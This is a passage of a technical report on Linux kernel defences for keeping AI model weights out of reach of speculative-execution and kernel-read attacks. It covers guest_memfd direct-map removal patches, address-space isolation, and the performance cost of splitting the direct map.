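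| Someone who obtains an unfiltered kdump image | Yes | The second kernel uses its own page tables |
| Transient-execution attack through the direct map | No | The speculative load has no translation |
| Transient-execution attack through the owner's mapping | Yes, if vulnerable code exists | The translation is still there |
| Attack on data in caches, buffers or registers | Yes, on affected processors | The data is already in the core |
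| Root on an ordinary machine | Yes | Root can debug the owner, load a module or boot another kernel |
| Root without any way to run code as the owner or the kernel, or to capture a memory image | Probably not | Root may still be able to read the weight file on disk |
| Code with full control of the kernel | Yes | It can map the page again |
| Malicious device | Yes, unless the IOMMU blocks it | DMA does not use the processor's page tables |

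## Hiding a virtual machine's memory from its host

When a program in a virtual machine (a guest) uses secret memory, the host kernel's direct map still covers that memory. Since July 2024, engineers at Amazon have been working on patches that would let the host kernel remove a guest's memory from the direct map. Programs inside the guest would not have to change.

### From first use to release

KVM runs a guest together with an ordinary host program called the virtual machine monitor (VMM), such as Amazon's Firecracker. The VMM sets up the guest's memory and emulates its devices. It can take that memory from guest_memfd, a file that exists only in RAM, similar to the one behind secret memory. Host programs normally cannot map this file, but an existing flag lets the VMM do so.

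The patches add another flag, GUEST_MEMFD_FLAG_NO_DIRECT_MAP, which the VMM sets when it creates the file. In version 12, which Roy and Kalyazin (2026) describe in *[PATCH v12 10/16] KVM*, a page's first use goes like this:

1. The guest touches an address that has no physical page behind it, and the processor hands control to KVM.
2. KVM looks up that position in the guest_memfd file. If there is no page yet, the kernel allocates one and fills it with zeros.
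3. The kernel marks the page's direct-map entry as invalid, flushes the TLB for that address and sets a bit to record that the entry is gone.
4. KVM enters the page in the tables that translate the guest's addresses, and the guest carries on.

If the VMM accesses the page first, the kernel does the same work before adding the page to the VMM's page table. Step 3 can fail because splitting a large direct-map entry requires memory. KVM then returns an error and does not hand over the page.

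When the kernel frees the page, it restores the direct-map entry. This cannot fail, as Kalyazin (2026) points out in *[PATCH v3 01/26] set_memory*, because the kernel has already done any splitting. Unlike memfd_secret's code, which wipes the page after restoring the entry, version 12 does not wipe it. Any data the guest left there is readable through the direct map again until something overwrites it, unless the administrator has set the kernel to wipe every page it frees. A host that has just shut down an inference server could still have much of the model in its free memory.

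### How KVM reads memory it has hidden

KVM itself sometimes has to read or write guest memory. For example, when a guest on an x86 machine accesses an emulated device, KVM may have to fetch the guest's instruction from memory and decode it. KVM also writes clock data into a page that the guest reads.

In the first draft, *Unmapping guest_memfd from Direct Map*, Roy (2024) considered three ways to keep this working. The guest could explicitly share the pages KVM needs, KVM could use a mapping in the VMM's address space, or KVM could put each page back in the direct map while using it. Roy chose to put pages back because an earlier discussion had ruled out the VMM's mapping. This briefly exposed some pages, which Roy considered acceptable because they would hold clock data, page tables and kernel code. The draft could not boot a guest with more than one virtual processor, because several processors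 could keep their clock data in the same page and the code allowed only one such use of a page at a time.

The series later switched to the VMM's mapping. In version 12, the VMM maps the guest_memfd file and gives KVM the address, and KVM reads the memory with user-access functions such as `copy_from_user`. These functions work here, as they do on secret memory, because the kernel is running on the page tables of the process that has the mapping. If a hostile guest triggers a speculative load in the host kernel, the kernel is running on the page tables of that guest's VMM, which don't map other guests' memory. Corbet considered this enough to protect a guest from another guest's attacks on the kernel.

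With this flag, the VMM can read all of the guest's memory. Roy and Kalyazin intend the flag for guests whose owners trust the host's user-space programs with all of that memory. An attacker who takes over the VMM can read the weights. Root can also read them by attaching a debugger to the VMM.

### One marker for hidden pages

The kernel has to keep these pages away from code that would try to read them through the direct map. For secret memory, it does this with special checks in page pinning, mlock and the build-ID lookup. Roy (2026), in *[PATCH v12 06/16] mm*, replaces these checks with a general marker, AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP, which the kernel sets on files whose pages are missing from the direct map. Any code that currently refuses secret memory would refuse every file with the marker. Roy assumes that such code refuses secret memory because it cannot handle pages missing from the direct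 map.

All guest_memfd files already carry a different marker, AS_INACCESSIBLE, but Roy could not reuse it because some of those files stay in the direct map. Under pKVM, a version of KVM that protects guests from their host, the kernel should still be able to pin the parts of guest memory that the host may map.

The new marker would extend secret memory's ban on pinning to every guest with hidden memory. This is a problem for GPUs, which normally depend on pinning.

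### Where the 60% figure comes from

In the cover letter for version 12, *[PATCH v12 00/16] Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, Kalyazin (2026) argues that unmapping guest memory blocks Spectre-style attacks through the direct map, as it does for secret memory. Kalyazin puts roughly 60% of speculative-execution issues in this category, citing a table in *Quarantine*, a paper by Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues (2023) about running guests and the host kernel on separate processor cores. The table lists 27 known attacks on Intel processors and where each gets its data.

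The 60% figure is not in the table, which lists "mapped memory" as the origin of the leak for 13 of the 27 attacks, or 48%. Another four leak from the L1 data cache, the core's innermost cache. The engineers probably got their figure by including those four, which makes 17 attacks, or 63%.

It is doubtful whether those four belong. One is Meltdown, which reads kernel memory through an existing mapping, so removing the mapping does help. Another is L1TF. Removing the direct-map entry stops an L1TF attacker from using the host kernel to bring a neighbour's data into the cache, but it doesn't stop the attacker from reading data that is already there.

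"Mapped memory" is also broader than the direct map. In *Quarantine* it includes memory that any thread on the core had mapped at some point, possibly before the attack, because data can stay in caches after the mapping is gone. Some of the 13 attacks could therefore use the VMM's mapping or the guest's own. The table also counts types of attack regardless of how practical each one is. "About half" would be a safer summary, though it would still describe the memory that attacks can leak from rather than the attacks that the patches have been shown to stop.

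The cloud attack described earlier is better evidence, because it failed against other virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, where the host had already unmapped guest memory.

### Two years of patches

The series went through three drafts and nine numbered versions between July 2024 and April 2026. The first draft did not flush the TLB after removing an entry. Version 7, Roy's *[PATCH v7 00/12] Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, added the flush in September 2025 with a setting to turn it off, but version 12 always flushes.

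Brendan Jackman, a developer at Google, tried version 7 with an experimental branch of Firecracker that hides guest memory. The branch is part of what Jackman calls the Firecracker team's "secret-free" effort. The guest failed to boot because the clock data that KVM should have supplied was all zeros, so the guest's kernel divided by zero. When Jackman killed Firecracker, the host sometimes crashed. It had tried to clear a newly allocated page at 0xFFFF888012804000, but that address had no entry in the direct map. Jackman suspected that the kernel had freed the page without restoring its entry, much like the page-fault bug that Big Sleep found in memfd_secret.

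Corbet listed other obstacles in March 2026. Breaking up the direct map and flushing the TLB on every core both take time, and the memory-management developers did not want to let loadable modules edit the direct map. KVM can be built as a loadable module, and the newest patches make the functions for removing and restoring direct-map entries available only to KVM's module.

In April, Sean Christopherson, who maintains KVM for x86, objected to the design itself. He said it "feels wrong" for guest_memfd to remove and restore direct-map entries page by page, because the rules for when a marked page was really missing from the map would then depend on which part of the kernel owned the page (quoted in Itazuri, 2026, in the thread under *[PATCH v12 10/16] KVM*).

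Takahiro Itazuri took over the series in May, when Nikita Kalyazin left Amazon, according to Stoakes (2026) in *[PATCH v12 00/16] Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*. Itazuri agreed to move the work into the page-cache code, which also manages the pages of files that exist only in RAM. A marked page would then stay out of the direct map as long as it belonged to its file.

Jackman (2026) built a prototype in July and described one problem with it in the *[PATCH v12 10/16] KVM* thread. The kernel zeros a guest page when it is first used, but by then the page would already be out of the direct map. Jackman planned to solve this with the mermap, which maps hidden pages briefly.

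Developers could first build fast support for hidden pages, with secret memory as its only user, or they could first add the guest_memfd flag and accept that it would be slow. Jackman preferred to build the fast support first, even though this would temporarily add complexity to "optimise secretmem", which "nobody cares about". Christopherson mainly wanted the memory-management work kept separate from guest_memfd. Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviewed the work on the memory-management side, agreed with Jackman's choice.

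On 26 July 2026 Jackman posted the result as 26 patches, *[PATCH v3 00/26] mm* (Jackman, 2026). They include the shared marker, the mermap and ALLOC_UNMAPPED, an option for allocating pages that are already hidden. Secret memory would use these features first and guest_memfd later. The page-cache code would also wipe marked pages before freeing them, which would deal with the leftover data in version 12, although Jackman doubted that users other than secret memory would want this. Several developers had approved the marker by version 12, but Jackman removed their approvals in *[PATCH v3 03/26] mm* (Roy, 2026) because the code had changed so much.

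Neither series appears to have a newer version as of early December 2026. The guest_memfd flag is still a proposal, and it now depends on memory-management work that is also under review.

### Encrypted guests

Servers with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can encrypt a guest's memory in hardware so that the host cannot read it. Version 12 does not offer the flag to either kind of guest. These guests have less to gain from it, since the direct map leads only to encrypted data.

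KVM's own use of the direct map is also a practical obstacle. Its TDX code has to flush private pages from the processor's caches, and it relies on the direct map to do so. Edgecombe (2026) confirmed in *[PATCH v9 07/13] KVM* that only private pages need to be flushed. On AMD machines, KVM copies the guest's initial contents into memory through a temporary kernel mapping, normally the direct map. The mermap could replace that mapping.

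Ackerley Tng, who works on guest_memfd at Google, could not think of a reason to hide TDX private memory but was uneasy about leaving encrypted guests without any plan (Tng, 2026, *[PATCH v12 10/16] KVM* thread). Jackman asked what these guests would gain from having their memory hidden, other than a page fault instead of a more serious machine-check error when the host made a mistake.

Christopherson replied that encrypted guests also have shared memory (quoted in the same thread by Stoakes, 2026). They leave it unencrypted so the host can use it, and another guest might be able to leak it. Christopherson expected less secrecy for data a guest had chosen to share, and mostly wanted to avoid a design that could never support encrypted guests. Jackman had not considered shared memory and agreed that it would eventually need protection. This could matter for weights, because an encrypted guest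 may have to pass data to a device through shared memory.

### An inference server with its own GPU

When an inference server runs in a guest with hidden memory, the guest's page cache, the server's buffer and the staging buffer are all in guest memory, so none of them is in the host's direct map. The guest's kernel has its own direct map and can pin its own pages, so the loader and the GPU driver work without changes. Hidden guest memory is therefore much easier to use for weights than secret memory, which a GPU driver cannot pin. But it protects only against the host side, and a read bug in the guest's kernel would still expose everything.

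Loading the weights into the guest may also leave copies in the host's memory. In Roy's 2024 tests, Firecracker had to pass disk data through its own ordinary buffer because the host could not pin the guest's pages. That buffer is in the host's direct map. So is the host's page cache, which also holds a copy if the VMM reads the disk image through it. An operator can avoid readable copies in both places by keeping the weight file encrypted until it is inside the guest.

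The GPU is a harder problem. The VMM normally gives a guest its own GPU through VFIO, the kernel's framework for handing devices to user programs. It often also uses iommufd, a newer interface for managing the IOMMU. The guest's driver can choose any guest page for a transfer, usually without notifying the host, so the host has to map all the guest's memory in the IOMMU beforehand and keep it from moving.

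To map memory from the VMM's address space for the GPU, iommufd pins the pages. AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP would make the pinning fail with EFAULT, so the VMM could not map the hidden memory for the GPU. The GPU does not need the direct map, but the ban on pinning applies to every caller.

The kernel could instead look up the pages through the guest_memfd file. iommufd can already map files with IOMMU_IOAS_MAP_FILE, but a June 2026 documentation patch by Alex Mastro lists only ordinary memfds and certain dma-bufs (buffers that drivers share through file descriptors) as supported. *[RFC PATCH kernel] iommufd*, which Kardashevskiy posted in February 2026, would add guest_memfd to that call. The patch finds the physical pages from the file and skips pinning, on the grounds that guest_memfd already keeps them in place. It is for encrypted guests, whose private memory the VMM cannot map, but the same approach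 could work for hidden memory.

Christopherson rejected the patch's assumption that the VMM will remove the IOMMU mapping before it frees part of the guest's memory. A faulty or hostile VMM could leave the mapping in place, and the GPU could then read or overwrite a page that the kernel had reassigned. Jason Gunthorpe, who maintains iommufd, suggested that guest_memfd notify iommufd when this happens, so that iommufd can cut off the device's access to the whole area. Christopherson thought such a blunt response could be acceptable if it was clearly documented from the start.

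Much of the remaining discussion concerned guests that switch pages between private and shared. On Intel machines, a device that reaches a private page through an ordinary mapping can force the host to restart. An unencrypted guest with hidden memory has no private pages to switch, so Gunthorpe's simpler fix might be enough for it.

Kardashevskiy's patch would also work poorly with version 12 of the hiding patches, because it takes pages from the file without going through either of the places where version 12 removes direct-map entries. A page that iommufd requested first would stay in the direct map until the guest or the VMM accessed it, even if the GPU was already using it. Jackman's redesign would avoid this by hiding each page when it is added to the file.

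In July, Woodhouse (2026) proposed another route in *[RFC PATCH 05/11] iommufd*, having iommufd accept dma-bufs from a sample provider of guest_memfd memory. Like Kardashevskiy's patch, it was a request for comments. Until a change like one of these is merged along with the hiding patches, to assign a GPU to a guest, an operator using the mainline kernel has to leave that guest's memory in the host's direct map.

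## How address-space isolation limits speculative leaks

Secret memory and hidden guest memory both cause problems when the kernel has a good reason to use a page it has hidden. Address-space isolation (ASI) avoids this by giving the kernel two sets of page tables: a full set that maps everything, as the kernel's page tables do now, and a restricted set that leaves out sensitive data. The kernel uses the restricted set whenever possible and switches to the full set when it needs a hidden page.

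An attacker who can make the kernel carry out an ordinary read still gets the data, because that read triggers the switch like any other. ASI defends only against transient-execution attacks, in which the processor never commits the read.

### Switching between address spaces

*Address Space Isolation (ASI) 2024* (Jackman, 2024) calls the kernel's normal, full address space the unrestricted address space. The restricted address space is a copy of it without mappings for the sensitive pages.

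The kernel begins a system call in the restricted space. If the call needs no sensitive data, the kernel can finish it there. Otherwise, the first access to a sensitive page causes a page fault, and the kernel switches to the full space. It switches back before returning to the potentially hostile program or guest.

Jackman's September 2024 slides, *Address Space Isolation*, show where ASI interrupts an attack like the one described earlier. The secret isn't mapped in the restricted space, so the kernel can't speculatively load it there. When the kernel has to enter the full space, it can undo the attacker's training by clearing the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses where a program will go next. When it leaves, it can flush the caches and buffers that might hold traces of the secret.

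Doing this cleaning on every kernel entry would be very slow. With ASI, the kernel does it only when it touches sensitive data, so the cleaning can be more thorough. The 2024 version was meant to erase all the training for indirect branches, whose destinations the processor has to predict, even on processors with no known practical exploit. Jackman expected many users to reject that policy and thought the kernel should offer others.

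### Which pages are sensitive

The kernel marks a page as sensitive or nonsensitive when it allocates the page. Jackman's patches add a flag, `__GFP_SENSITIVE`, and include it in `GFP_USER`, the standard set of options for allocating memory for programs, so a program's data is sensitive by default. Everything else, including most of the kernel's own data, stays mapped in the restricted space.

Treating only user pages as sensitive leaves some secrets exposed, because the kernel can hold them in its own memory. Jackman considered the reverse policy of treating all memory as sensitive unless a developer marked it as safe. That would be more secure, but a small change elsewhere in the kernel could then cause many extra switches and an unexplained slowdown. Jackman preferred to start with user pages and add more later. The September 2024 slides describe this approach as probably enough to stop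 all existing attacks but "obviously not watertight".

Changing a page's status later is slow. The kernel has to flush TLBs on other cores to hide a mapped page, and it has to overwrite any secrets left in a hidden page before mapping it. Jackman's September 2025 patches therefore keep free sensitive and non-sensitive pages in separate groups, so the kernel can usually find a page that already has the right status.

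### A system call that reads another process's page

Suppose a model server holds part of a weight file in physical page 0x12345. An administrator's debugging tool has permission to read the server's memory and calls `process_vm_readv`.

1. The kernel starts the call in the tool's restricted address space. This maps the tool's own memory at its usual addresses, as well as the kernel's code and non-sensitive data.
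2. The kernel checks the tool's permission, looks up the server's page tables and pins page 0x12345. It has not needed the page's contents yet, so it can stay in the restricted space.
3. It tries to read the page at its direct-map address, 0xFFFF888012345000. The restricted page tables have no entry for that address, and the processor raises a page fault.
4. The fault handler clears the branch predictor, switches to the full page tables and finds that the address is valid there. It lets the kernel retry the read.
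5. The read succeeds, and the kernel copies the data into the tool's buffer.
6. Before returning to the tool, the kernel flushes the caches and buffers that might hold traces of other data and switches back to the restricted space.

The tool gets the data it asked for, and the call takes somewhat longer.

Now suppose an unprivileged attacker tries to read the same page with the bounds-check attack described earlier. The attacker trains the branch predictor to expect the check to pass, then supplies an index that leads to 0xFFFF888012345000. The processor speculatively attempts the load but gets no data, because it has no translation for the address. When it finds that the check failed, it discards the load and the page fault the load would have caused. The fault handler never runs, so the kernel never switches to the full address space.

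Address-space isolation does not stop a kernel read bug in which the check is missing altogether. In that case the load is not speculative, so its page fault takes effect. The handler finds that the address is valid, switches to the full address space and retries the load, and the attacker receives the weights. The handler cannot check whether the kernel should be reading that address. Secret memory stops this attack because the full page tables have no entry for the weights either.

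Like secret memory, ASI also does not stop root, code running in the kernel or a malicious device.

### Who has to be protected from whom

The flushes in the example differ because the two sides of each switch trust each other differently. *Let's merge ASI*, Jackman's slides from December 2025, describes this with a model of "domains", which are the kernel with everything mapped, each ordinary process and each guest. A process trusts the kernel and a guest trusts its VMM, but not vice versa.

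When control passes from one domain to another, the old domain may have trained the branch predictor to attack the new one, and the old domain's data may still be in the caches, where the new one can find it. The kernel has to guard against each threat only where the domain at risk does not trust the other.

| Switch | Clear the branch predictor? | Flush caches and buffers? |
|---|---|---|
| Process to the full kernel address space | Yes | No |
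| Full kernel address space to process | No | Yes |
| One process to an unrelated process | Yes | Yes |
| VMM to its guest | No | Yes, unless the VMM holds no secrets |
| Guest to its VMM | Yes | No |

VMScape, an attack published in 2025, exploited the situation in the last row. A malicious guest trains the branch predictor and then causes its VMM to run. The VMM's speculative execution follows that training and exposes the VMM's own data. Linux's existing defences focused on protecting the host kernel from the guest, and the predictor could still contain the guest's training when the kernel passed control to the VMM. Linux fixed this by clearing the predictor with an IBPB, a processor command that stops earlier training from affecting later indirect branches.

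ASI's flushing rule would have covered VMScape. A guest and its VMM are separate domains, so the kernel has to clear the predictor between them even if no one has found a way to exploit that switch. Unmapping memory would not have helped, because the VMM's data has to be mapped in the VMM. According to Jackman's timeline, the version of ASI that added protection for ordinary processes already mitigated VMScape, and Google had shared that version before the attack became public.

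That is a good argument for the model, although the slides include no test of ASI against the attack. In October 2025, Dave Hansen, one of the maintainers of the kernel's x86 code, had asked Jackman to show concretely how much simpler and faster ASI would be than "the IBPB silliness that we ended up with".

### Leaks that remain

The whole direct map is available again while the kernel is in the full address space, so ASI relies on the flushes to protect data there. The 2024 version cleared only the branch predictor's training for indirect branches. The bounds-check attack exploits the prediction of conditional branches, so vulnerable code might still leak data if an attacker could make it run after a legitimate switch to the full address space.

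Another gap exists on processors that run two threads on each core. The threads share caches and some internal buffers, so an attacker on one thread can watch them while the kernel works on the other, and flushing on the way out comes too late. Hertogh and colleagues used a second thread this way in their cloud attack. ASI should stop the first half of that attack, in which the host kernel speculatively loads a neighbour's data, but not the theft of data that is legitimately in the shared cache.

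Jackman's planned solution is "stunning", which would halt the other thread while sensitive data is exposed. The September 2024 benchmark ran without any such protection, and under the December 2025 plan, stunning would come well after the first version of ASI.

ASI also leaves a process's own mapping in place, so leaks through that mapping remain possible, as they do with secret memory.

### From guests to ordinary processes

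Kernel developers proposed several related ideas in 2019. One was process-local memory, which is kernel memory mapped only in the address space of the process it serves. The Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Kernel Address Space Isolation* covered the use of process-local memory with KVM. Mike Rapoport, who later wrote memfd_secret, proposed running system calls with only a small part of the kernel mapped and mapping more as needed.

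Alexandre Chartre, a developer at Oracle, first posted address-space isolation patches for KVM in May 2019, in an attempt to stop guests from stealing data across the two threads of a core. By July, the work had become a general kernel framework with KVM as one user, as Chartre explained in *Kernel Address Space Isolation*. That version could run a virtual machine with a full operating system, but some cases still crashed or hung the host. Chartre later removed the KVM part from the series so that developers could consider the framework on its own.

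Chartre's code inspired Google's version. Google's engineers presented it in 2020, and Junaid Shahid posted it as patches for KVM in 2022. Shahid's patches had an intermediate category for memory that was safe to map for one process but not for others. Jackman took over the public work and dropped this category in July 2024 to make the patches smaller.

The 2024 version still protected only against malicious guests, so it overlapped with the Amazon patches. In *Unmapping KVM Guest Memory from Host Kernel*, a March 2024 discussion, Jackman called ASI "a bigger hammer" because it can hide any data from any of the kernel's mappings. Jackman accepted in 2025 slides that cloud providers will probably end up with something like the Amazon approach. But that approach requires the provider's whole software stack to support guest_memfd, and it does not help Linux users who do not run their programs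 in virtual machines.

Jackman (2025) recalls that when the kernel's x86 developers discussed ASI in September 2024, they were not really interested in a version that worked only for KVM. They would still have had to write a separate fix for each new processor flaw to protect ordinary programs, while also maintaining ASI. In January 2025, Jackman posted a version that also protected against ordinary processes.

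### The cost of reading files

The January 2025 version cut file-read throughput by 70% in Jackman's test, which read files 4 KB at a time with FIO, a storage benchmark. The kernel treated the whole page cache as sensitive, so every such read had to switch to the full address space. These switches were mostly unnecessary, because a process that calls `read` on a file it is allowed to open is entitled to the contents.

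The test made the overhead look unusually high. It ran on an Intel Sapphire Rapids server, and Jackman had set the kernel to run an IBPB and another predictor-clearing operation on every switch to the full space, whether or not that processor needed them. Small reads are also close to the worst case, because the kernel has to switch for every 4 KB it copies. Jackman called the policy unrealistic but expected the page cache to be a serious problem under any other policy.

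By August 2025 Jackman had a prototype that avoided most of these switches. It maps a file's page briefly in a part of the kernel's address space that belongs to the current process, copies the data and removes the mapping. This facility later became the mermap. Jackman (2025), in *First steps for ASI (ASI is fast again)*, reports these results, again from a Sapphire Rapids machine with an IBPB on each switch to the full space:

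| Test | ASI off | ASI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random file reads on tmpfs, per second | 1,003,102 | 871,928 | 13.1% fewer |
| Compiling the kernel on the host | 34.84 s | 37.50 s | 7.6% longer |
| Compiling the kernel in a guest | 52.73 s | 55.80 s | 5.8% longer |

The prototype's fix works only for tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its files in RAM. Jackman chose tmpfs because the slowdown is most extreme there, since reads don't wait for a disk. Other filesystems would need the fix in the kernel's general file-reading code, so the 13% figure indicates ASI's potential more than what a user of that branch would see on an ordinary disk.

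At Lorenzo Stoakes's request, Jackman reran the host compilation without the IBPB and found a 5.0% slowdown. Jackman guessed that most of it came from flushing the TLB on every switch, which Google's internal version avoids. The remaining unnecessary switches happened mainly when the kernel changed tasks, zeroed new pages or copied a page that two processes shared.

Jackman found the numbers "kinda disappointing" and did not consider a 13% loss acceptable, but thought they showed that the page-cache problem was solvable. Hildenbrand (2025), in *First steps for ASI (ASI is fast again)*, asked how confident Jackman was of that and what slowdown to expect in the long term. These questions are still hard to answer from public data, because the best figures come from Google's private version.

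### Google's version and the wait for a merge

Google runs ASI in production. In July 2024 Jackman reported that it slowed every end-to-end performance measure by less than 5%, and often by less than 1%. These figures cover only virtual machines. Google had not deployed ASI for ordinary processes, so it had not encountered the page-cache problem. Some workloads also needed optimisations that the public patches lacked.

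Jackman described Google's production code and the public patches as "totally different" in how they handle the direct map. He expected that as Google used ASI more widely, its approach would hit a performance problem the company could not fix.

It is also unclear how much of Google's cloud uses ASI. The attack by Hertogh and colleagues succeeded there, but with ASI active it should have failed unless the vulnerable code ran after a switch to the full address space. More likely, the machines they rented were not using ASI.

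Jackman posted the first part of ASI for merging in September 2025. The 21 patches built the restricted version of the direct map but did not yet run the kernel in it. Stoakes had encouraged Jackman to submit the core of ASI, switched off by default and with its drawbacks documented, but Hansen explained that the kernel does not accept purely preparatory code and that each stage has to do something useful for users when it is merged.

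So Jackman looked for useful pieces of ASI. One attempt reorganised the existing processor defences around the domain model. It worked, but Jackman thought it changed a lot of code for little benefit. A better candidate was a fast way to allocate unmapped pages, which both ASI and Amazon's effort to hide guest memory needed. The December 2025 plan was to merge that part first and the initial version of ASI in 2026.

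Progress has been slower than that. According to LWN's *Leading items*, Jackman told a developers' summit in May 2026 that feedback had been positive but too few people were reviewing the patches, which were dauntingly large. The 26 patches from July 2026 contain only the shared groundwork, and Jackman calls them a "Trojan horse" for ASI. As of early December 2026, ASI does not appear to have reached the mainline kernel.

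Developers of Xen, a hypervisor separate from KVM, are working on their own version of address-space isolation. Dunlap posted a second batch of patches (*x86*) in September 2026, before Xen had accepted any of the first.

### What it would do for weights

A loader would benefit from ASI without any changes. It reads the weights into a buffer made of user pages, which the kernel would treat as sensitive. The kernel would also treat the page cache as sensitive, which is an important advantage over secret memory, since secret memory does not cover the page cache.

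ASI also doesn't need to ban page pinning. The full address space still maps every page, so when kernel code reads a pinned page through the direct map, it triggers a switch to that address space instead of a crash. A GPU driver could pin a process's buffer as it does today.

Some copies of the weights could remain in the restricted address space. Under Jackman's initial policy, the kernel would not treat a driver's staging buffer as sensitive if the driver allocated it as ordinary kernel memory. The same is true of network buffers, which would hold weights if one server sent them to another. Developers would have to mark these allocations as sensitive individually.

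The overhead of loading weights should be well below the 70% in Jackman's first test, even without the mermap. After switching to the full address space, the kernel can normally stay there until the system call ends. Reading a 100 GB file in 4 KB pieces would take about 24 million switches, but reading it 16 MB at a time could take as few as 6,000. After loading, a server that keeps its weights in GPU memory has little need for the kernel to access the host copies again.

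## What it costs to remove pages from the direct map

Secret memory and the patches for hiding guest memory both take pages out of the direct map one at a time. Each removal can split a large page-table entry into small ones, and the kernel has to flush the TLB on every processor after each one. This hardly matters for a key, but weights fill millions of pages. The measurements so far suggest that the flushes add more overhead than the split entries, which developers worried about for years.

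### Splits and flushes

The kernel builds the direct map from the largest entries it can, which on x86 cover 2 MB or 1 GB each. Large entries keep the page tables small and take up less of the TLB, because one cached 2 MB translation covers as much memory as 512 cached 4 KB translations.

A page-table entry is valid or invalid as a whole, so the kernel cannot hide just 4 KB of the memory that a 2 MB entry maps. It must first replace that entry with a table of 512 entries that map 4 KB each, then mark one of them invalid. The new table takes up another 4 KB page. The kernel can still reach the other 511 pages, but it needs a separate translation for each.

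On many x86 machines a core can flush only its own TLB, so for each flush the kernel has to interrupt all the other cores and wait for them to finish. This takes longer on machines with more cores, and the interrupted cores may be running programs unrelated to the weights.

Kalyazin's function for removing a page, part of the July 2026 patches, accepts only single 4 KB pages, so that a removal either succeeds or fails completely. On some architectures it may flush the TLB twice, because the code that edits the direct map already flushes it. Putting a page back needs no flush, since processors generally do not cache invalid entries.

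Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, which comes to 140 GB:

- 140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million pages to remove
- 140,000,000,000 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 66,800 entries of 2 MB to split
- 66,800 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 273 MB of extra page tables

The table compares this with a 1 GB staging buffer (2^30 bytes). The last row uses an illustrative flush time of one microsecond, but a flush on a large server can take several times as long.

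| | 1 GB buffer | 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB pages to remove, each with a flush | 262,144 | 34.2 million |
| 2 MB entries to split | 512 | 66,800 |
| Extra page tables | 2 MB | 273 MB |
| Total flushing time at 1 µs each | 0.26 s | 34 s |

The extra page tables add only 0.2% to the memory the weights use. The flushing time is more significant, at least for a loader that hides the whole model. A loader that instead hides one 1 GB buffer and reuses it for the whole file needs 262,144 flushes, regardless of the file's size.

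These figures assume that the hidden pages fill whole 2 MB blocks, in which case the splits do little harm while the weights are in place because the kernel doesn't need any of the small entries. Scattered pages are worse because the kernel would then be using small entries for its own data too. A server with 1 TB of RAM has 524,288 blocks of 2 MB, and 34 million scattered pages could split every one of them, which would take 2 GB of page tables.

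The splits also remain after the weights are gone. On x86, hiding a page clears several bits in its page-table entry, and restoring the page sets only some of them again, so the restored entry can differ from its neighbours and fail to merge with them. Yang's June 2026 patches for rejoining the split mappings restore the missing bits before trying to merge the entries.

### How much large entries help

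The September 2020 discussion of Rapoport's secret memory patches included an early test of how the size of direct-map entries affects performance. It measured the time in seconds to compile a kernel on a machine whose direct map used 1 GB, 2 MB or 4 KB entries. "Mitigations" are the kernel's defences against processor flaws such as Spectre.

| Build | 1 GB | 2 MB | 4 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| On SSD, mitigations on | 308.75 | 317.37 | 314.9 |
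| On SSD, mitigations off | 305.25 | 295.32 | 304.92 |
| In RAM, mitigations on | 301.58 | 322.49 | 306.54 |
| In RAM, mitigations off | 299.32 | 288.44 | 310.65 |

The 4 KB map was never the fastest, but it was at most 3.8% slower than the 1 GB map. Oddly, it was faster than the 2 MB map in both tests with mitigations on, but slower in both with mitigations off. Kernel developer Peter Zijlstra pointed out that the results had no error margins. He thought that if they were real, saving five seconds on a build was a good argument for 1 GB entries.

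Intel then ran a much larger set of 259 tests, using 11 benchmarks on four kinds of server (Xing, 2021, *Test report for kernel direct mapping performance*). The 1 GB map was fastest in 45% of them, the 2 MB map in about 30% and the 4 KB map in about 20%. On average, the 4 KB map was slowest on all four machines, while the 1 GB and 2 MB maps were each fastest on two.

The results depended on the workload. With 256 to 512 GB of memory, 1 GB entries did best on benchmarks that stress the kernel, such as hackbench, which passes messages between many tasks. But 4 KB entries did best on a network benchmark, a load test of in-memory databases and compiling the kernel. In the 2020 table, they had never done best at compiling the kernel. Xing concluded that 1 GB entries were a good default, but that these results were no reason to avoid smaller entries where they improve security.

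In a discussion of the results under the same title (Hocko and Xing, 2021), Michal Hocko said he had expected much larger differences and wondered whether such narrow benchmarks had put enough pressure on the TLB. His doubt is reasonable, because if the TLB can cover a test's data with either large or small entries, the test reveals little about how entry size affects performance.

Rapoport was slower to give up on large entries. In March 2023 he was still citing Intel's report to argue for a new allocator that would limit splitting by keeping hidden pages together. By May he had changed his mind, and told that year's memory-management summit that the kernel community no longer needed to worry about splitting the direct map, according to LWN's *Leading items*. He had benchmarked the allocator to justify merging it, but any improvement was far smaller than the noise, with similar results on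 AMD and Intel processors. Even a direct map made entirely of 4 KB entries caused only a "single-digit" percentage slowdown.

Rapoport's explanation was that programs occupy most of the TLB, so the kernel will almost certainly miss each time it starts running, whatever size the TLB entries are. James Bottomley suggested that better speculative execution in newer processors might also hide the delay from a miss.

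The conclusion covered only the kernel's data. Large entries still seemed to help with its code. Rapoport had earlier cited gains of 0.6% to 0.9% from an allocator for executable memory proposed by developers of BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. This exception matters little here because hiding weights affects data.

Vlastimil Babka asked how much memory the extra page tables would need, and Rapoport answered that it was too little to worry about. A weight loader's extra page tables would also be small relative to the weights, but the loader would need the limit on locked memory, which caps the damage ordinary users can do, to be raised or lifted.

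Dave Hansen found Rapoport's data interesting but thought developers were still "pretty far away" from saying that the kernel does not need large mappings (Hansen 2024, *Direct Map Removal for guest_memfd*). Kevin Brodsky, a developer at Arm, proposed a session on the subject for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference. He wrote that recent measurements on x86 and arm64 "suggest a more nuanced picture" and that developers should consider power use as well as speed (Brodsky 2026, *Direct map fragmentation*). The proposal gives no figures, but it lists seven attempts since 2021 to reduce the splitting, four of them from 2026.

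For a machine that serves a model, the most useful result is the one for the fully split map, because hiding more pages cannot split the map further. The single-digit performance loss there is probably an upper limit on the slowdown from splitting in comparable workloads. The loss may well be smaller on an inference server, where the GPU does most of the computation, but none of the benchmarks named in these discussions tests a model server.

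### Pools of hidden pages

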